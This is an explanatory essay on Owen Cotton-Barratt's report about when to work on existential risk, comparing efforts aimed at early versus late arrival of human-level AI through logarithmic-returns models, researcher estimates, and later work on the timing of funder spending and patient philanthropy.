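# Cotton-Barratt's "Allocating risk mitigation across time": when to work on existential risk

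## The two ideas the report builds on: Ord on the timing of work, and logarithmic returns

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published the twelve-page technical report *Allocating risk mitigation across time* in 2015. It discusses how to set priorities among efforts to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. It mainly argues that, other things equal, people should do this work earlier and aim it at risks that might come early. Nobody knows when each risk will arrive, and more people will probably join the effort later, so less total work will have been done on a risk if it comes early. Because extra work brings diminishing returns, adding to that smaller total tends to help more. Cotton-Barratt applies this mainly to artificial intelligence (AI), suggesting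 that scenarios in which AI arrives soon may deserve more attention than their low probability would indicate.

The argument builds on an essay by Toby Ord, a philosopher at the same institute, about when to do different kinds of work, and on Cotton-Barratt's own series of posts about problems of unknown difficulty.

### Ord on when to do which work

Work against existential risk will stretch over decades, and in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (3 July 2014), Ord argues that an hour of it can be worth far more in one decade than in another. How much more depends on the kind of work. Direct work, which Ord and Cotton-Barratt call object-level work, addresses the risk itself, such as technical research on making AI safe. Meta-level work, such as strategy research, training, fundraising and community building, improves or enlarges later efforts.

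Ord weighs five considerations, and only nearsightedness favours waiting. Nearsightedness means that the further off a danger is, the less we know about what will help against it. Ord's example is a person who believes AI is the largest existential risk and spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may later learn that another risk mattered more, that her part of the AI problem was not the critical one, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that it would have been better to work on regulation. In any of these cases, her choice was not foolish, but she would have achieved more by waiting until the danger was closer and she knew more about it.

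Course setting, by contrast, is a reason to work early. It means finding out which direction an effort should take and steering it that way. Ord imagines effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it, building up a large group of specialists in one particular risk when they should be building up people with general skills. The longer they continue, the more effort they waste, so research that would reveal the mistake is most valuable at the start.

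Self-improvement is also better done early because the benefits last longer, as with a university degree taken at the beginning of a career. Ord counts only improvements that last and need little upkeep. For an organisation, these include becoming more efficient and, in particular, less likely to collapse.

Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money in a bank or the stock market might earn a few per cent a year after inflation, so the pay from an hour's work now, if invested, would buy about two hours of labour in two or three decades. Movement building can grow faster, because recruits recruit others. Ord expects a movement to grow by ten per cent a year or more until it has reached the people who are easiest to interest, and then to level off. He thinks one early hour could well produce a hundred later ones. But a movement that grows too quickly may lose its core values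 or fall apart.

The last of the five considerations is serial depth. Some jobs have stages that must be done in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. If averting a risk takes a long chain of discoveries, each depending on the one before, then adding many researchers in the final years cannot make up for a late start. Serial depth is the only consideration that supports early direct work for its own sake, and the one Ord is least sure of. Examples from business suggest a lead time of a couple of years at most, which is short when the risk is decades away.

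Ord gives rough sizes for the main effects, based on judgements of what is plausible rather than on calculation. Specific research done now may have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, because it could turn out to be misdirected in so many ways. Labour that produces growth now, or that improves the direction of the effort, may produce ten times as much value. If both figures hold against the same baseline, an hour of community building in 2014 was worth a hundred hours of specific technical research that year, and community building would still rank higher if either figure were wrong by a factor of ten.

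Ord therefore recommends more meta-level work (course setting, self-improvement and growth) in the decade after 2014, and more direct research in the decades after that. Career advice might change accordingly, first favouring movement building or course setting, then gathering flexible resources such as money and influence, and finally specialist technical work.

All this takes time, so it matters a good deal when the danger arrives. An effort that grows by ten per cent a year takes about 24 years to become ten times as large, and one that grows by twenty per cent takes about 25 years to become a hundred times as large. Ord inferred that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years off, based on a survey that the institute had run in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 170 of the 549 people surveyed replied. The median reply gave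 an even chance by 2040 of AI that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Among the 29 who answered from a list of 100 highly cited AI authors, the median was 2050.

Ord did not mention that the median respondent in the same survey also gave a one-in-ten chance of such AI by 2022, only eight years after his essay. A plan that spends its first decade mostly on growth would do little to help if AI arrived that early, and Cotton-Barratt's report addresses this case.

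In *Broad Timelines*, an essay that the research organisation Forethought published in March 2026, Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. His threshold differs slightly from the survey's, but the date is almost the same, and it is now 12 years away instead of 26. An effort that grows by ten per cent a year roughly triples in 12 years. Other forecasters disagree widely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all think AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an expert median of 2050 for a demanding definition of general AI, on condition that it arrives before 2100.

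Ord allows for some early direct research. It can show whether a risk is credible, or win the academic respectability that brings in many more researchers. It can also keep a movement from becoming too abstract to hold its members. But in these cases the research is valuable because it helps with course setting, self-improvement or growth. In the 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt credits Ord with the thesis that community building and course setting should come first, takes it as the starting point, and partly offsets it with a further reason for direct work now. Ord accepted that reason in a later note to his essay.

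### Logarithmic returns

That further reason depends on a rule for how quickly extra work loses value as the total grows. Cotton-Barratt had worked out such a rule in a series of posts for the Global Priorities Project, a group that studied how to choose between causes. The series began in 2014 with *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*.

It is about one-off problems whose difficulty nobody can estimate even to the nearest power of ten, such as writing down a concrete description of human values. Giving a laptop to every child is hard, but a competent planner could estimate the cost.

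Cotton-Barratt supposes that such a problem is completely solved once total work reaches a threshold D, and not solved at all before then. Nobody knows D, so people can only assign probabilities to its possible values. If they are unsure even of its order of magnitude, the distribution will be wide and fairly smooth on a logarithmic scale, where 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced. The simplest approximation gives the same probability to every tenfold range between a lowest plausible difficulty *a* and a highest plausible difficulty *b*.

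The rest is arithmetic. By the time total work reaches *x*, it has covered the part of the scale that runs from *a* to *x*. The chance that D lies in that part equals its share of the whole length:

chance of success by total *x* = ln(*x*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling of *x* covers the same distance on the scale, so every doubling adds the same amount to the chance of success. A single extra unit covers less and less distance as *x* grows. The slope of the curve gives its value:

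gain from one extra unit at total *x* = 1 / (*x* × ln(*b*/*a*))

The logarithm in the second formula does not depend on *x*, so the value of an extra unit of work is proportional to 1/*x*.

Suppose a problem might need anything from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, with a third of the probability in each tenfold band. If the total is going to be 100 researcher-years, the chance of success is one third, and one more year adds 1/(100 × 6.9), or about 0.14 percentage points, where 6.9 is the approximate natural logarithm of 10,000/10. If the total is going to be 1,000, the chance is two thirds, and one more year adds a tenth as much, about 0.014 points. Doubling the total from 100 to 200 raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, and so does doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000, but the second doubling takes ten times as much labour.

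Those figures apply to someone planning in advance. A team that has already worked for 100 years without success knows that D is greater than 100, so only two of the three bands remain, and its chance of success in the next year rises to about 0.22 points. After 1,000 years without success, the chance is about 0.043 points, so the ratio between the two cases drops from ten to five. Cotton-Barratt's report compares, in advance, the total work that different problems will have received by the time someone needs the solution, so the plain 1/*x* rule is the right one for it. The value of an extra year depends on that final total, even if the total is still small when the researcher does the work.

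AI safety involves many problems with different thresholds, a situation Cotton-Barratt covers in a later post on whole fields of research. Suppose the problems in a field range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, and the harder ones are on average no more valuable than the easier ones. Each tenfold band of difficulty then holds about as many problems, and about as much benefit, as the band below it, but takes ten times as much work to solve. Researchers who solve the easy problems first will again get roughly equal benefit from every doubling of effort.

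Tackling the problems in other orders gives similar results. In one of Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet trials, researchers worked on 100 problems in parallel, and the return on extra work after 1,000 units was about a quarter of the return after 200. The 1/*x* rule predicts a fifth. These arguments are theoretical; a companion post, *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), examines observed cases.

Guesses about difficulty affect the answer less than guesses about how much work other people will do, which matters a good deal when comparing early and late risks. In the example above, widening the range of possible difficulty from three powers of ten to six would halve the value of an extra year, while raising the total amount of work from 100 to 1,000 would divide it by ten. Cotton-Barratt points out that this matches an informal method already used by the charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers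 adviser 80,000 Hours, who rate causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Neglectedness is the 1/*x* term. Tractability contains the logarithm, so it can seldom change the result by more than a factor of ten or so, provided the problem is soluble and might turn out to be easy.

That proviso matters for problems like sending people to other stars, which is certain to be hard. A little extra work on it today lies below the bottom of the range and achieves almost nothing. If a problem may be impossible, Cotton-Barratt advises multiplying the value of working on it by the probability that it is possible.

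The rule also fails where people know the minimum or maximum work a job could need. A job that includes 1,000 units of predictable labour on top of an unknown part cannot succeed before those units are done. A job with a slow but sure method that takes 100,000 units has extra probability of success concentrated at that figure. Even in favourable cases the flat distribution is only a local approximation, though Cotton-Barratt expects it to be off by not much more than a factor of two in the middle of the range.

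For whole fields, the logarithmic approximation is worst near the beginning and the end, and it does not apply where one discovery outweighs all the others. AI safety was a young field in 2015, and it was not obvious that its problems were comparably important.

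## The report's argument and its two models

If a danger arrives in ten years, nearly all the work on it has to come from people who can start now, whereas over fifty years many others can contribute too, in a richer world. By the 1/*x* rule, a year of research therefore does more good in the early case. Anyone who weighs the two cases only by likelihood and stakes will put too little work into the early one.

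Cotton-Barratt also gives a simpler reason to prefer work that pays off soon. Another catastrophe may strike before a distant danger arrives, or unforeseen events may ruin the preparations for it. If the chance of this were one per cent a year, a plan that pays off in ten years would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving that long, and one that pays off in fifty years about 60 per cent. At that rate the effect is modest, whereas the total amount of work could easily differ tenfold.

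### Two scenarios for AI

To roughly estimate the size of these effects, Cotton-Barratt considers two scenarios. In AI-soon (S), people first have to deal with roughly human-level general AI between 2015 and 2035. In AI-later (L), this happens between 2035 and 2085. He leaves out the possibility that AI takes longer still, because work done in 2015 would probably matter less in that case.

The 20-year boundary is somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly marks where the best strategies diverge. AI-soon calls for direct work, perhaps on the value-loading problem of how to give an AI the values its makers intend. Researchers might also have to guess what kind of AI will arrive, to solve at least some cases in time. AI-later allows time for a more comprehensive approach, and for meta-level work such as encouraging people to pursue careers in AI safety, which could take decades to have an effect.

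### The direct-value model

In the direct-value model, work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt does not believe this, but finds it informative to look at the direct effect alone. The value *v* of a little extra work on a scenario is the probability *p* of facing that scenario, multiplied by the chance *m* that the extra work solves the problem:

v(S) = p(S) × m(S)

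v(L) = p(L) × m(L)

Nobody knows how difficult either problem is, so *m* follows the 1/*x* rule, with an adjustment for nearsightedness. Let *n* be the relevance of work done now, compared with work done when AI has nearly arrived. Let *r* be all the relevant work, past and future, that the problem will have received by the time people need the solution. Then *m* is proportional to *n*/*r*, and dividing the value for S by the value for L gives

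v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

A result above 1 favours AI-soon. The last fraction has L on top because a larger total makes each extra unit of work less valuable. If AI-later will end up with ten times as much work as AI-soon, an extra unit on AI-soon counts for ten times as much as one on AI-later.

The probability *p* is absolute, as judged from today, so p(L) already allows for the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Since nobody knows *r*, the calculation should use the average of 1/*r*, which can differ greatly from one divided by the average of *r*. Suppose AI-soon is equally likely to receive 10 or 1,000 researcher-years. The average total is 505, but the average of 1/*r* is about 0.05, the same as for a guaranteed total of about 20. Extra work on a scenario is therefore much more valuable than the average total would indicate when there is a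 serious chance that hardly anyone will work on it.

### The growth model

Cotton-Barratt then considers the opposite extreme, the growth model. Earlier work attracts more people and money, so the total work on each problem grows exponentially until people need the solution. If someone increases the total by one per cent, it stays one per cent higher from then on.

Under this assumption, the arrival date does not affect how much an extra year of early work adds to the chance of success. If people have put 100 researcher-years into a problem and the total grows by ten per cent a year, it will be about 259 after 10 years and 4,526 after 40. One extra researcher-year at the start adds about 2.6 to the first total and 45 to the second, an increase of one per cent in both cases. Under logarithmic returns, a one per cent increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whatever the total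 is.

In general, let *h* be the work done so far and *G* the factor by which it will grow. An extra unit now becomes *G* units, and each of them is worth 1/(*hG*), so together they are worth 1/*h*. The comparison between the scenarios becomes

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)]

The relevance factor *n* is also absent. Cotton-Barratt does not explain why, but a likely reason is that most of the benefit here comes from later workers, who will see the danger more clearly.

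Cotton-Barratt accepts that the assumptions are probably unrealistic. Some growth has causes other than earlier work, and growth may level off before AI arrives. Ignoring these two points favours AI-later. The model also treats work on the two scenarios as independent, although work on one may well stimulate work on the other. It is unclear which scenario this simplification favours.

### The estimates and what they imply

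Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the four ratios from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The researchers gave eight estimates of the probability ratio after a discussion, and five estimates of each of the other ratios without one. In the table, a ratio's break-even value is the value at which the two scenarios would be equally valuable if the other ratios stayed at their medians. A higher value favours AI-soon.

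| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median | Break-even, direct-value model | Break-even, growth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of facing the problem | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of work done now | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 0.45 | not used |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total work, past and future | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 | 3.0 | not used |
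| h(L)/h(S) | Work done so far | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 | not used | 4.5 |

With the medians, the two models disagree:

direct-value model: 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

growth model: 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

Extra work on AI-soon is about three times as valuable as extra work on AI-later if we count only direct effects. If we count only growth effects, work on AI-later is about 1.5 times as valuable.

The range is far wider when the individual estimates are used. In the direct-value model, multiplying the lowest estimates gives a ratio of AI-soon's value to AI-later's of about 0.12, which makes AI-later about eight times as valuable. Multiplying the highest makes AI-soon 153 times as valuable. In the growth model, the ratio ranges from 0.17 to 17. These are outer limits, since perhaps none of the researchers gave the lowest answer to every question, or the highest.

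Changing one ratio at a time is more informative. In the direct-value model, only the lowest estimate of total work, 1.4, reverses the result. The lowest estimate of relevance brings the scenarios almost level, at 1.1, and even the lowest probability ratio leaves AI-soon well ahead. The growth model's result is more fragile because two of the five estimates of past work put AI-soon ahead, and so does the highest estimate of the probability ratio.

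If AI were certain to arrive by 2085, the median ratio of 0.22 would mean an 18 per cent chance of AI-soon. On the same assumption, the break-even chance, above which AI-soon would take priority, would be about 6 per cent under the direct-value model and 25 per cent under the growth model.

Other people at the time thought early AI was more likely than the institute's researchers did. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, which summarises the survey Ord had used, adds a date of 2075 for a 90 per cent chance of AI to the median dates of 2022 for a 10 per cent chance and 2040 for a 50 per cent chance. Linear interpolation between these dates gives about a 39 per cent chance of AI by 2035, and so a probability ratio of roughly 0.7. This is a rough estimate, because medians for separate questions do not add up to one person's forecast. But with that ratio and the other medians unchanged,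 AI-soon wins in both models, by about ten to one in the direct-value model and two to one in the growth model. The disagreement between the models therefore depends on the researchers' fairly low probability for early AI.

### What Cotton-Barratt concludes

Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie somewhere between them. That alone does not show which scenario is better to work on. If direct and growth benefits are additive, the median estimates favour AI-soon only if the growth benefit of a unit of work on AI-later is less than about seven times its direct benefit.

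Cotton-Barratt is most confident that neither scenario is more valuable than the other by several orders of magnitude. If so, an unusually good opportunity in one can easily be better than a typical opportunity in the other. The report draws here on *Factoring cost effectiveness*, a Global Priorities Project post that treats a project's value as the value of its area multiplied by a leverage ratio. The ratio is how effective the project is compared with the area as a whole, and it depends on such things as whether the plan is sensible and how competent the team is. By the direct-value model's median result, a project on AI-later that is five times as effective as typical work in its area would be better than typical work on AI-soon.

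Cotton-Barratt also concludes that work on AI-later is useful mainly because it attracts attention and further work, so people should design it largely for that purpose. Its direct contribution will be a small part of a total built up over decades. He is less sure how such work compares with direct work on AI-soon, since each model compares the scenarios by only one kind of benefit.

The median estimates allow a rough comparison across the models. The growth value of a unit on AI-later is p(L)/h(L), and the direct value of a unit on AI-soon is p(S) × n(S)/r(S). AI-later is about 4.5 times as likely as AI-soon and has already received three times as much work. Even if work done now on AI-soon is fully relevant and nobody adds to the existing total, growth work on AI-later is worth about 1.5 times as much as direct work on AI-soon. If the total for AI-soon instead grows tenfold, it is worth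 about 15 times as much. This is another form of Ord's case for meta-level work, and it holds only if a unit of work today raises all later work in proportion, for as long as 70 years. Direct work on AI-soon can be worth more only if growth falls well short of that.

On the main practical question, Cotton-Barratt says that the models "weakly suggest" more focus on AI-soon. They make it a serious possibility that AI-soon is the better target despite its lower probability, but they do not prove it.

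The report also concludes that better estimates would be valuable, because using a different researcher's numbers could reverse the answer. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, describes a follow-up project to produce such estimates, with a recommended grant of $119,670. The researchers planned to take probabilities for AI's arrival from existing forecasts and ask experts about other quantities. They would assess nearsightedness by looking at how well people in the past had predicted which measures would help against coming challenges.

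### Work that will probably look wasted

Because explicit models can be brittle, Cotton-Barratt also asks whether people would naturally do too much or too little work on AI-soon. People like close, concrete problems, which might lead them to do too much. But they also hate being wrong and looking silly, which might discourage them from doing enough. If the chance of AI-soon is one per cent, then in most of the 99 per cent of cases where it does not happen, people will look back and think the true probability was much lower, perhaps zero. It is hard to ask anyone to give twenty years to work that will very likely look wasted. Cotton-Barratt tentatively judges that this second effect is stronger, which agrees with the models' weak support for more work on AI-soon.

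The one per cent figure is only an illustration, but it would change the models' results. If AI-later had an 80 per cent chance, the probability ratio would be about 0.013, and work on AI-later would be about five times as valuable even under the direct-value model. People's reluctance is a reason to do more work on AI-soon only if AI-soon is likely enough to justify the work.

Work on AI-soon could also make it harder to get attention for AI-later. If this work grows very large and gives the impression that AI is certainly coming soon, its supporters may lose credibility when AI does not arrive on schedule. Cotton-Barratt thinks people can guard against this.

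### A portfolio of efforts

Since the scenarios call for different work and neither is clearly the better target, the report leans towards a portfolio of separate efforts over neglecting one scenario or looking for a single strategy that suits both. Cotton-Barratt (2017) developed this idea in a talk that divided the future more finely. If AI is less than 10 years away, only people who are already well placed may be able to help. If it is 10 to 25 years away, people have time to build careers, networks and academic fields. If it is 25 to 60 years away, laying solid foundations matters more than working quickly. Beyond 60 years, it is best to build broad institutions that will help later generations deal with whatever they face.

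In the talk, leverage means how much a year of work would affect the outcome if a given scenario turned out to be real. This is different from the leverage ratio of a single project. Multiplying a scenario's leverage by its probability is a reasonable start, but leverage changes as people take up the available opportunities. Cotton-Barratt therefore suggests that people discuss together how best to divide the overall work. Each person can then consider where the actual division falls short and which gaps they are best suited to fill.

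Most projects should still have one main scenario in mind, because people who plan only for AI "at some point" may overlook concrete opportunities, such as offering help to those who could have influence soon. Projects should also avoid making things worse in the other scenarios. For example, if campaigners announced that AI was definitely five years away and it was 25 years away, many people would ignore the next warning.

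### The terms in the appendix

In the appendix, Cotton-Barratt restates both models for any two existential risks and adds several terms. One accounts for the possible difficulties of one problem spanning a wider range than those of the other. It comes from the ln(*b*/*a*) in the Global Priorities Project post's formula for the value of an extra unit.

The growth model also adds a ratio of growth rates, in case one problem attracts support more easily than the other. Cotton-Barratt expects this ratio to be close to 1 but does not derive it. The growth rate and the arrival date both cancel in the calculation above, so the ratio would matter only if extra work on one problem brought in more than a proportional share of later work.

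Neither addition is likely to change the results much. The appendix ends with a more serious caution that both models rely heavily on logarithmic returns, so their conclusions could change substantially if returns diminish at a different rate.

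## Where the result depends on its assumptions: the shape of returns, other people's work, and saving money

### How quickly returns diminish

Both of Cotton-Barratt's models value an extra unit of work at 1/*x* when the total is *x*. A more general rule is 1/*x*^*a*, where *a* sets how quickly returns diminish. If *a* is 0, every unit is worth the same, and if it is 1, returns are logarithmic. In the direct-value model, the median total for AI-later is ten times the total for AI-soon, and the other two medians multiply to 0.33, so

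v(S)/v(L) = 0.33 × 10^*a*

The growth model's result also changes, because the arrival date cancels out only under logarithmic returns. A unit of work done now grows into *G* units, each worth 1/(*hG*)^*a*. If the final totals again differ tenfold, the ratio is 0.066 × 10^*a*.

| *a* | Direct-value model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 0.375 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.21 |
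| 1 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| 1.5 | 10.4 | 2.1 |

Values above 1 favour AI-soon. Both models favour AI-later if *a* is below about 0.48, and both favour AI-soon if it is above about 1.18. They disagree in between. The report's weak preference for AI-soon would therefore not hold if returns diminished much more slowly than logarithmically.

Some returns barely diminish. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of clearing a pile of rubbish from a back garden, where each load costs about as much to remove as the one before, so *a* is close to 0. Returns to charity can diminish at an intermediate rate. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* shows that if funders take the best opportunities first, and the amount they could spend at cost-effectiveness *c* or better is proportional to 1/*c*^*k*, then the value of an extra dollar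 falls as 1/*x*^(1/*k*), where *x* is the amount already spent. In 2021 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy used an exponent of 0.375 for GiveWell's returns, which would put AI-later slightly ahead in the direct-value model.

The best reply is that safety research is a different kind of problem. GiveWell recommends charities that mostly repeat programmes already known to work, whereas nobody in 2015 knew what making AI safe would take. Open Philanthropy itself treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. A commenter under the tractability post calls the logarithmic rule "essentially an ignorance prior", meaning an assumption to use when you know little about a problem's structure. The commenter's counterexample is the COVID vaccine. Nobody had spent anything on one when the virus emerged, yet doubling a budget of $1 million would have achieved almost nothing, because $2 million could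 not pay for delivery to billions of people. Doubling $100 billion would have helped a great deal.

People who learn that AI safety has a large fixed cost of this kind should therefore drop the 1/*x* rule, but they may not learn much from trying and failing. Wu (2026) points out in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* that a failure may mean that the problem is hard or only that the idea was bad.

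The table also assumes that the two problems are equally hard, which matters whenever *a* is not 1. If AI-later needs ten times as much work as AI-soon for the same chance of success, the direct-value ratio at *a* = 0.5 goes back up from 1.04 to 3.3. The comparison therefore depends on both how much work each problem will receive and how close that work will bring people to a solution.

### When success is very unlikely or nearly certain

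Many people picture the chance of success, *P*, as an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. The first efforts achieve little, later ones achieve a lot, and the last ones add little to a chance that is already high. If the horizontal axis is total work, the value of an extra unit of work is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), so it is greatest when *P* is 50 per cent.

Two invented cases show how much this could matter. If the chance of success is 2 per cent in AI-soon and 30 per cent in AI-later, a unit of work has about ten times as much leverage in AI-later. If the chances are 50 and 95 per cent, it has about five times as much leverage in AI-soon. After multiplying by the medians for probability and relevance, AI-later would lead by about 32 to one in the first case, and AI-soon by only 1.7 to one in the second. On this view, someone who thinks early AI would almost certainly end badly should work on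 later AI, however neglected the early problem is.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord faced this objection to a similar argument. In August 2014 they advised safety researchers to focus on a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within months or less, because society would have little time to add to the total work. A reader asked whether that depended on where each scenario lay on an S-shaped curve. According to a reply beneath the post, it does, but the adjustment is probably modest. The S-shape is plausible if the horizontal axis is logarithmic, and then an extra unit of work probably does more good before the midpoint than at it. An S-shape on a linear axis would require a very good understanding of the problem and good reason to trust it.

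On a logarithmic axis, the value of an extra unit is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*)/*x*, and dividing by *x* restores the tenfold advantage of the smaller total. In the first invented case, the two scenarios become almost equal before they are weighted by probability. In the second, AI-soon's lead grows from about fivefold to fiftyfold.

AI-later would regain its tenfold lead in the first case only if the early chance of success were about 0.2 per cent instead of 2. If both scenarios lie on one curve, a tenfold increase in work then raises the chance from 0.2 to 30 per cent. A curve that steep means the planner is 80 per cent sure that the difficulty lies in a range whose top is only about seven times its bottom. Cotton-Barratt instead assumes that people do not know even the order of magnitude of the difficulty. The objection is therefore strong only for people who are both very pessimistic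 about early AI and unusually sure how hard the problem is.

Some people who work on AI risk are not so pessimistic. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, writes in *Success without dignity* (2023) that "We aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve" and that things could go many different ways, the situation in which extra effort helps most. He is discussing AI takeover risk in general, so his view supports work on AI-soon only if it also holds when AI arrives early.

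### A model of when to spend

Funders can save money to spend in later years, which researchers cannot do with their labour, but neither of Cotton-Barratt's models includes this option. Cook and Corlouer (2022) build a model around it in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They imagine one funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk and decides each year how much to spend on research and on influence over AI developers, and how much to save. They use optimal control, a mathematical method for finding the best path of decisions over time, to find the spending schedule with the highest chance of success.

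In its simplest form, without influence, the model has three equations:

M′ = *r*M − *x*

R′ = *x*^η

U = ∫ *p*(*t*) / (1 + e^(−*l*(R(*t*) − R₀))) d*t*

Capital M earns a return *r* and shrinks by the year's spending *x*. Spending adds to a stock of research R, with diminishing returns within each year because η is less than 1. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as R grows, reaching 50 per cent at R₀, and *l* sets how steep the curve is. The overall chance of success, U, is the average of this curve over the possible arrival dates of general AI, weighted by their probability *p*(*t*).

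Cook and Corlouer set η at 0.3 for research. Ten times the spending in one year then produces only about twice as much research, so a funder who saves everything for the last moment wastes most of it. Research also loses only about 3 per cent of its value a year in their main estimate. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for computing power inside an AI company, where safety knowledge gained early reduces more of the danger still to come.

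The full model combines research and influence into a single measure of preparedness. Influence fades quickly, with a half-life of about 2.8 years, and becomes more expensive as others compete for it. The model applies a discount rate of 2 per cent a year to allow for other catastrophes. The table gives the approximate average share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

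| Chance of success if AI had arrived in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were then spending at most 3 per cent a year. Compared with spending a constant 4 per cent, the best schedule improves the model's discounted chance of success by 39 per cent in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2 per cent in the hard case with a 2050 median. So spending too slowly is a serious mistake mainly if AI is close.

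The bottom row shows the effect of the S-shaped curve. If the problem is hard and AI is near, the funder must spend fast to have any chance of reaching the steep part of the curve, but if AI is decades away, it is better to let the money grow first.

For the same reason, it is sometimes better for a funder to prepare for arrival dates it thinks less likely. Someone who expects AI by about 2030 should still save for later dates if success is now very unlikely but a few more decades could raise preparedness to a level where success is much more likely. The discount rate must also be low, and influence must either stay fairly cheap or not matter much. In one example, the chance of success if AI arrived immediately is 0.1 per cent. Cook and Corlouer find that betting on long timelines in this way is only occasionally right.

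The opposite bet, spending quickly even though AI will probably take until 2050, makes sense if the discount rate is very high. It can also make sense if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence fades or becomes expensive quickly. Because people can make this bet only now, Cook and Corlouer want more research into when it is right.

The model's starting capital is a weak point. It assumes $4 billion for AI risk, derived from a 15 per cent share of the roughly $32.3 billion held by donors in the effective altruism community. That total includes $17 billion attributed to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the month after the paper was published. Without his money, a 15 per cent share is about $2.3 billion.

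Cook and Corlouer also assume that the community's money grows by 20 per cent a year, based on their estimate that it had $10 billion in 2015. Without Bankman-Fried's fortune, the money grew by only 6 or 7 per cent a year from then to 2022. In their own tests, less capital and slower growth both lower the best spending rate, though even with 5 per cent growth it is higher than the rate at which funders were then spending.

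A later test also supports a smaller increase. On 29 November 2022, Cook added a simulation that draws nearly all the inputs at random, to find a rate that works reasonably well across many possible worlds. The best constant rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year. Among schedules that change rate once, the best was about 8 per cent until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. These results rest on few samples, but they depend less on any one guess than the 35 per cent figure does.

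Cook and Corlouer say that leaving out outsiders' research is probably their model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. In Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model, other people's work is the main reason to favour AI-soon. Cook and Corlouer's model omits this factor, so its high spending rates are not independent evidence for the neglectedness argument. As a rough correction, they suggest raising the discount rate to allow for the chance that someone else solves the problem first. This favours faster spending, in line with Cotton-Barratt's first model.

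### Patient philanthropy

The economist Philip Trammell, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, is the strongest advocate of saving in this debate. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview about patient philanthropy (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), he suggests that donors consider waiting longer than a human lifetime. The US stock market has returned over 7 per cent a year for the past century. At that rate, money doubles about every ten years and grows about a thousandfold in a hundred. Later donors will also know more about how to do good. Nobody two centuries ago could have known that bed nets prevent malaria. Since the future may be very long, the time when money can do the most good is probably still ahead.

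Over much shorter periods, the same return could reverse Cotton-Barratt's result. A dollar saved at 7 per cent from 2015 to 2035 grows to almost four dollars. Under the 1/*x* rule, each of those dollars does as much for AI-later as a dollar spent in 2015, if the cost of research has not risen. The median advantage of AI-soon in the direct-value model is a factor of only 3.3, so a funder would do slightly better by saving for AI-later. The two options break even at a return of about 6 per cent a year. Work done in 2035 would also be better informed.

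That calculation compares direct spending on AI-soon with money in the stock market, and Cotton-Barratt argued in December 2020 that this is often the wrong comparison. He was writing about longtermists, who give great weight to the long-run future. "Patient" longtermists expect its critical moments to come after this century, while "urgent" ones expect some within a few decades. Patient longtermists shouldn't necessarily save more, because most longtermist spending pays for research, careers, books and community building, which can bring in more people and money later. Cotton-Barratt thought such spending had attracted resources much faster than the stock market had grown over the previous twenty years.

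A patient donor may therefore do better by giving money away now. Cotton-Barratt's examples of suitable projects include better voting systems and education, which might return ten times the original resources in 20 years or a hundred times in 40. These projects would tie up money for too long if a crisis came sooner, so an urgent donor has more reason to keep some cash ready. Cotton-Barratt thought the case for saving was slightly stronger for urgent longtermists than for patient ones. He tentatively recommended that both give more at the time, but he did not think either judgement was robust.

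His reply works only while good opportunities remain and the people those opportunities bring in keep the same aims. A movement cannot grow faster than the economy forever, and new members may spend their money on something else. The savings Trammell proposes are exposed to similar risks, since a war could destroy the foundation holding them or its trustees could abandon its purpose. The choice therefore depends on how much each option will return, and caring about later periods is not enough to settle it.

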